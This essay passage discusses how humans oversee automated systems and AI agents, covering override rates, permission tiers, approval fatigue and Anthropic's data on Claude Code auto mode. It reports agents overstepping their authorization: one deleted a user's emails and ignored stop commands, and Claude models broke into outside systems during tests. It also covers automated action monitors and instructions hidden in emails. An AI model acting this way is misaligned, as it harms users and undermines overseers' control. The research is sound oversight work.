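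Officials need authority over the whole system as well as single cases. An Australian official who doubted income averaging could have corrected a few files a day while the system opened thousands more. The EDPS wants officials' job descriptions to include the power to override the system, along with "stop-the-line" authority, a term borrowed from factories, to halt it entirely without fear of punishment. For the most serious decisions, the checklist calls for at least two people to review each case independently and for the office to record how often they disagree.

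The number of overrides doesn't show by itself whether reviewers are catching errors. Suppose a program makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer overrides 20. The reviewer may have caught every error, or may have changed 20 correct decisions and missed every error. A rate near zero, as in Poland, could mean that the program is excellent or that reviewers are afraid to disagree with it. A high rate is also a warning sign. The EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent correction, because it probably wasn't good enough to introduce.

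An office can interpret its override rate only by checking its reviewers' work. The checklist suggests auditing a sample of decisions, such as 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable results. It also recommends testing reviewers with deliberate errors, as long as these can't affect a real person. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, they are detecting about 30%, and the office can use that figure in the expected-loss formula instead of guessing.

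An office can do much of this before the system affects anyone, by running it on old cases and investigating the results properly. A very small test would have been enough in Michigan. If the agency had investigated 20 of MiDAS's accusations before sending out the rest, it could have expected to find about 17 innocent people, given the 85% error rate.

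## Applying the tests to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run code, search files, send messages and spend money as well as write text. A person states a goal in ordinary words, and the agent chooses which "tool calls", or uses of a tool, to make. An autopilot can only move an aircraft's controls, but an agent asked to "sort out the Leeds trip" might read a calendar, look up trains, email a colleague and buy a ticket.

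A single grade makes little sense for an AI agent, because the agent can read a harmless web page and, ten seconds later, do something nobody can undo. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for deciding permission at each tool call instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. The paper cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published for agents in about 15 months, so nobody could grade every possible use in advance.

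Grading a few common actions gives very different results:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Who would notice | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Nothing to undo | Usually none | Nobody needs to | Act freely |
| Edit a document with saved versions | Yes, in seconds | Small | The user, on reading it | Act freely |
| Buy something | Often, with a refund | Up to the spending limit | The user, from a receipt | Ask, or set a low limit |
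| Send an email | No | From embarrassment to a lost contract | The recipient, perhaps before the sender | Ask |
| Delete the only copy of a file | No | Possibly severe | Maybe nobody for months | Ask or block |
| Publish something | Partly, since others may have copied it | Severe if it is confidential | Strangers | Ask |

Even these categories are too broad, because they group the trivial deletion of a scratch file with the deletion of customer records. Agents most easily pass the test of whether there is time for review, since most of their actions can wait a few minutes, unlike emergency braking or a fast trade. A person could therefore approve each action, but it is difficult to keep that person attentive.

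### The usual design

Most agent products combine limited access with rules about when to ask. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the rules as three stages, which sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. With access limits added, the process works like this:

1. The user connects only the accounts and folders that the job needs. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it.
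2. Fixed rules block some actions completely, such as sending passwords outside the company.
3. Other rules let harmless or easily undone actions run without asking.
4. Everything else waits for a person. This usually includes payments, messages, deletions and publication.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an automatic mode that illustrates the third stage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can freely read files and edit those in its project folder, because programmers can review the edits with software that keeps earlier versions.

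Companies differ on which agent actions need approval. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* requires approval before its agent creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, even a calendar entry that would be easy to remove. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users can choose to allow only reading, low-risk actions, or all actions, but an action may need review if it is hard to undo, exposes sensitive information or affects another service. For agents that companies build for their staff, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change something need approval by default, but the agent's author can change this setting. An author who is tired of the prompts could turn them off for colleagues, who would then have to deal with any mistakes.

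Grading single actions also misses harm that builds up across several. Suppose an agent may spend up to $40 per purchase without asking. It could make 50 purchases in a day and spend $2,000. A daily limit solves that problem, but others are harder. For example, an agent that may both read a salary file and update a page the whole company can see might publish everyone's salary. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval screens that link each request to the agent's earlier actions and show their combined effect. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

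### How much freedom people give agents

The best data on agents' actions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic had Claude, its AI model, classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 73% seemed to have a human in the loop.

These figures have serious limits. They cover one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic found that it sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so 73% is an upper limit. Claude also classified each call in isolation, which would miss the salary problem. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

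Still, the 0.8% figure shows how much time a selective rule can save. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions. If a person spends ten seconds on each approval, confirming every call takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, while confirming only the eight takes 80 seconds. The person could instead spend five minutes on each of the eight and finish in 40 minutes. Giving all 1,000 calls the same attention would take 83 hours.

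A filter has to pick out the eight irreversible actions from the day's 1,000, and it will make mistakes. If it catches 95% of irreversible actions and wrongly flags 2% of the others, the person sees about 27 requests a day, and roughly two irreversible actions go ahead without review every five days. That is still far better than sending the person all 1,000 requests, provided the missed actions aren't disastrous.

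Anthropic also studied how programmers supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

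Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting don't show that people were catching dangerous actions. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Interrupting also can't recall an email that the agent has already sent. The longest turns now last over 45 minutes, which research on pilots suggests is a long time to keep watching.

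Newer figures show people checking even less. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97%, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### Approval fatigue

A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether people read the requests, because 97% of the requests may have been fine. To test whether people were reading them, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

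Anthropic's automatic check, a second AI model that reviews actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Adding the human reviewers would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because they caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the two had failed independently, the reviewers would have caught about 16 of them.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people protecting their own work. Anthropic also benefits commercially if customers let its agents run longer. The company did examine real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the tasks may have differed.

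In the March tests, the automatic check let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Other research supports the finding that people approve too much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to confirm each action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40%. Among the first 94 participants, those who instead wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who confirmed each action. Only 16 people wrote rules, however, so the true gap could be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

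Human review is weak partly because the prompts are poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had approved everything automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the user can't tell what the script will do without opening it.

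An approval prompt could at least state whether the user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes another option, which is to ask for one approval of a whole plan instead of one for each step. People seem to read plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single requests, though many rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger.

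A person can review an AI agent's plan without forming an independent opinion of it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 experienced analysts study data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts followed the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake, but an approved plan may reflect the agent's preferences more than the reviewer's.

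### When agents go beyond the request

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the agent had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the software apparently lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the messages to fit the model's memory. The agent began deleting emails. Yue used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to her computer.

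Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often AI agents do things their users haven't authorised. They built 286 tasks from real cases and ran each with four AI models in various setups, 6,864 runs in total. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the setup. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall. The researchers deliberately included situations likely to lead agents to overstep, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

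Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, since agents may ask more often on some kinds of task than others. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, so a real user who approves 40% of them would get less protection.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure, then had 73 experienced users rate short scenarios showing them. Users tended to expect that more severe kinds of failure would be harder to notice (the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control 4.24 out of 5 for severity, and asking for permission unnecessarily 1.93. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and only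 14 to 17 people rated each kind.

The ratings suggest that an agent in doubt should ask, but they reflect only the immediate annoyance of an unnecessary question. The more serious harm is that the user reads the next request less carefully, so designers who add prompts for trivial actions make important actions less safe.

An agent can also misjudge whether its actions have real effects. Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes Claude models that broke into outside systems during tests because they discounted evidence that they were acting in the real world.

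### Agents that shop and send email

Consumer agents have fewer ways to undo things than programming agents, whose users can restore yesterday's code. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots, which opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects. The user can't unsend an email to a landlord, and a cheap flight may not be refundable.

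The 0.8% figure is therefore a poor guide for these products. Suppose a personal agent makes 100 calls a day, including ten emails and two purchases. Those emails and purchases are hard to undo, and they make up 12% of its actions, 15 times the share in Anthropic's data. Confirming them all takes only 12 approvals a day, few enough that a person might read each one. Approval suits this kind of agent better than it suits one that runs thousands of commands.

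Consumer agents are also more exposed to manipulation, because they read text from people who may gain from a bad decision. A shop profits if the agent picks the expensive option, and anyone can send an email containing instructions. OpenAI warns users of its ChatGPT agent that a password reset code could end up on a malicious website. It advises them to enable only the apps they need for the current task and to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything."

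Precise requests help, but Yue's agent didn't follow hers even though it was precise. If she had given it permission to read her email but not to delete any, it couldn't have deleted anything, even if it lost her instruction. An instruction works only while the agent follows it, so limiting the agent's permissions is the better safeguard against actions the user can't undo.

### Giving agents more authority, and taking it back

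An agent's authority is easiest to widen one kind of action at a time. An engineer interviewed in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets Claude Code run automatically on all his own programming, but when it reviews a colleague's work, he checks each comment before it goes out. Anthropic also widened access to the automatic mode in stages. According to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a limited preview began in March 2026 and every Claude Code user got access on 10 July. In August the mode became the default on most individual and team plans, while large organisations got more time to review the change.

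A clean record is a good reason to widen an agent's authority, but it has to be long to be strong evidence. Suppose a company has checked 300 emails that an agent wrote and found nothing wrong. If 1% of the agent's emails were bad, 300 good ones in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the company can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but it would need about 3,000 clean emails to be as confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Checking 300 emails may be enough to let the agent confirm appointments, but far too little to let it send contracts.

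The record's reliability also depends on how carefully the reviewer checked. If the reviewer was clicking through and would have caught only 13.6% of bad emails, as Anthropic's testers did, 300 approvals give about as much evidence as 41 careful ones, and the error rate could be as high as 7%. A company that wants to stop approving each email should first have somebody read a sample carefully.

Taking authority back should be quicker than granting it. The user needs a stop control that works from anywhere, which Yue didn't have. Even a good one can't recall what the agent has already sent, just as a kill switch can't reverse a trade. Disconnecting the agent's accounts is more reliable than telling it to stop. Permission can also expire automatically. Some programming agents let users approve an action once or for a single session, and Claude Code's automatic mode goes back to asking a person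 after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

All of this assumes that somebody can still withdraw the authority. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it expects to let AI systems do more by themselves as trust in them grows, but it considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back a much bigger step. It urges extreme caution about such decisions and wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. Anthropic also tells Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during this period, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

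This applies the reversibility test to the delegation itself, and it seems right. But a constitution for one company's models can't stop customers from gradually becoming as dependent on an agent as the Finnish accountants were on their program.
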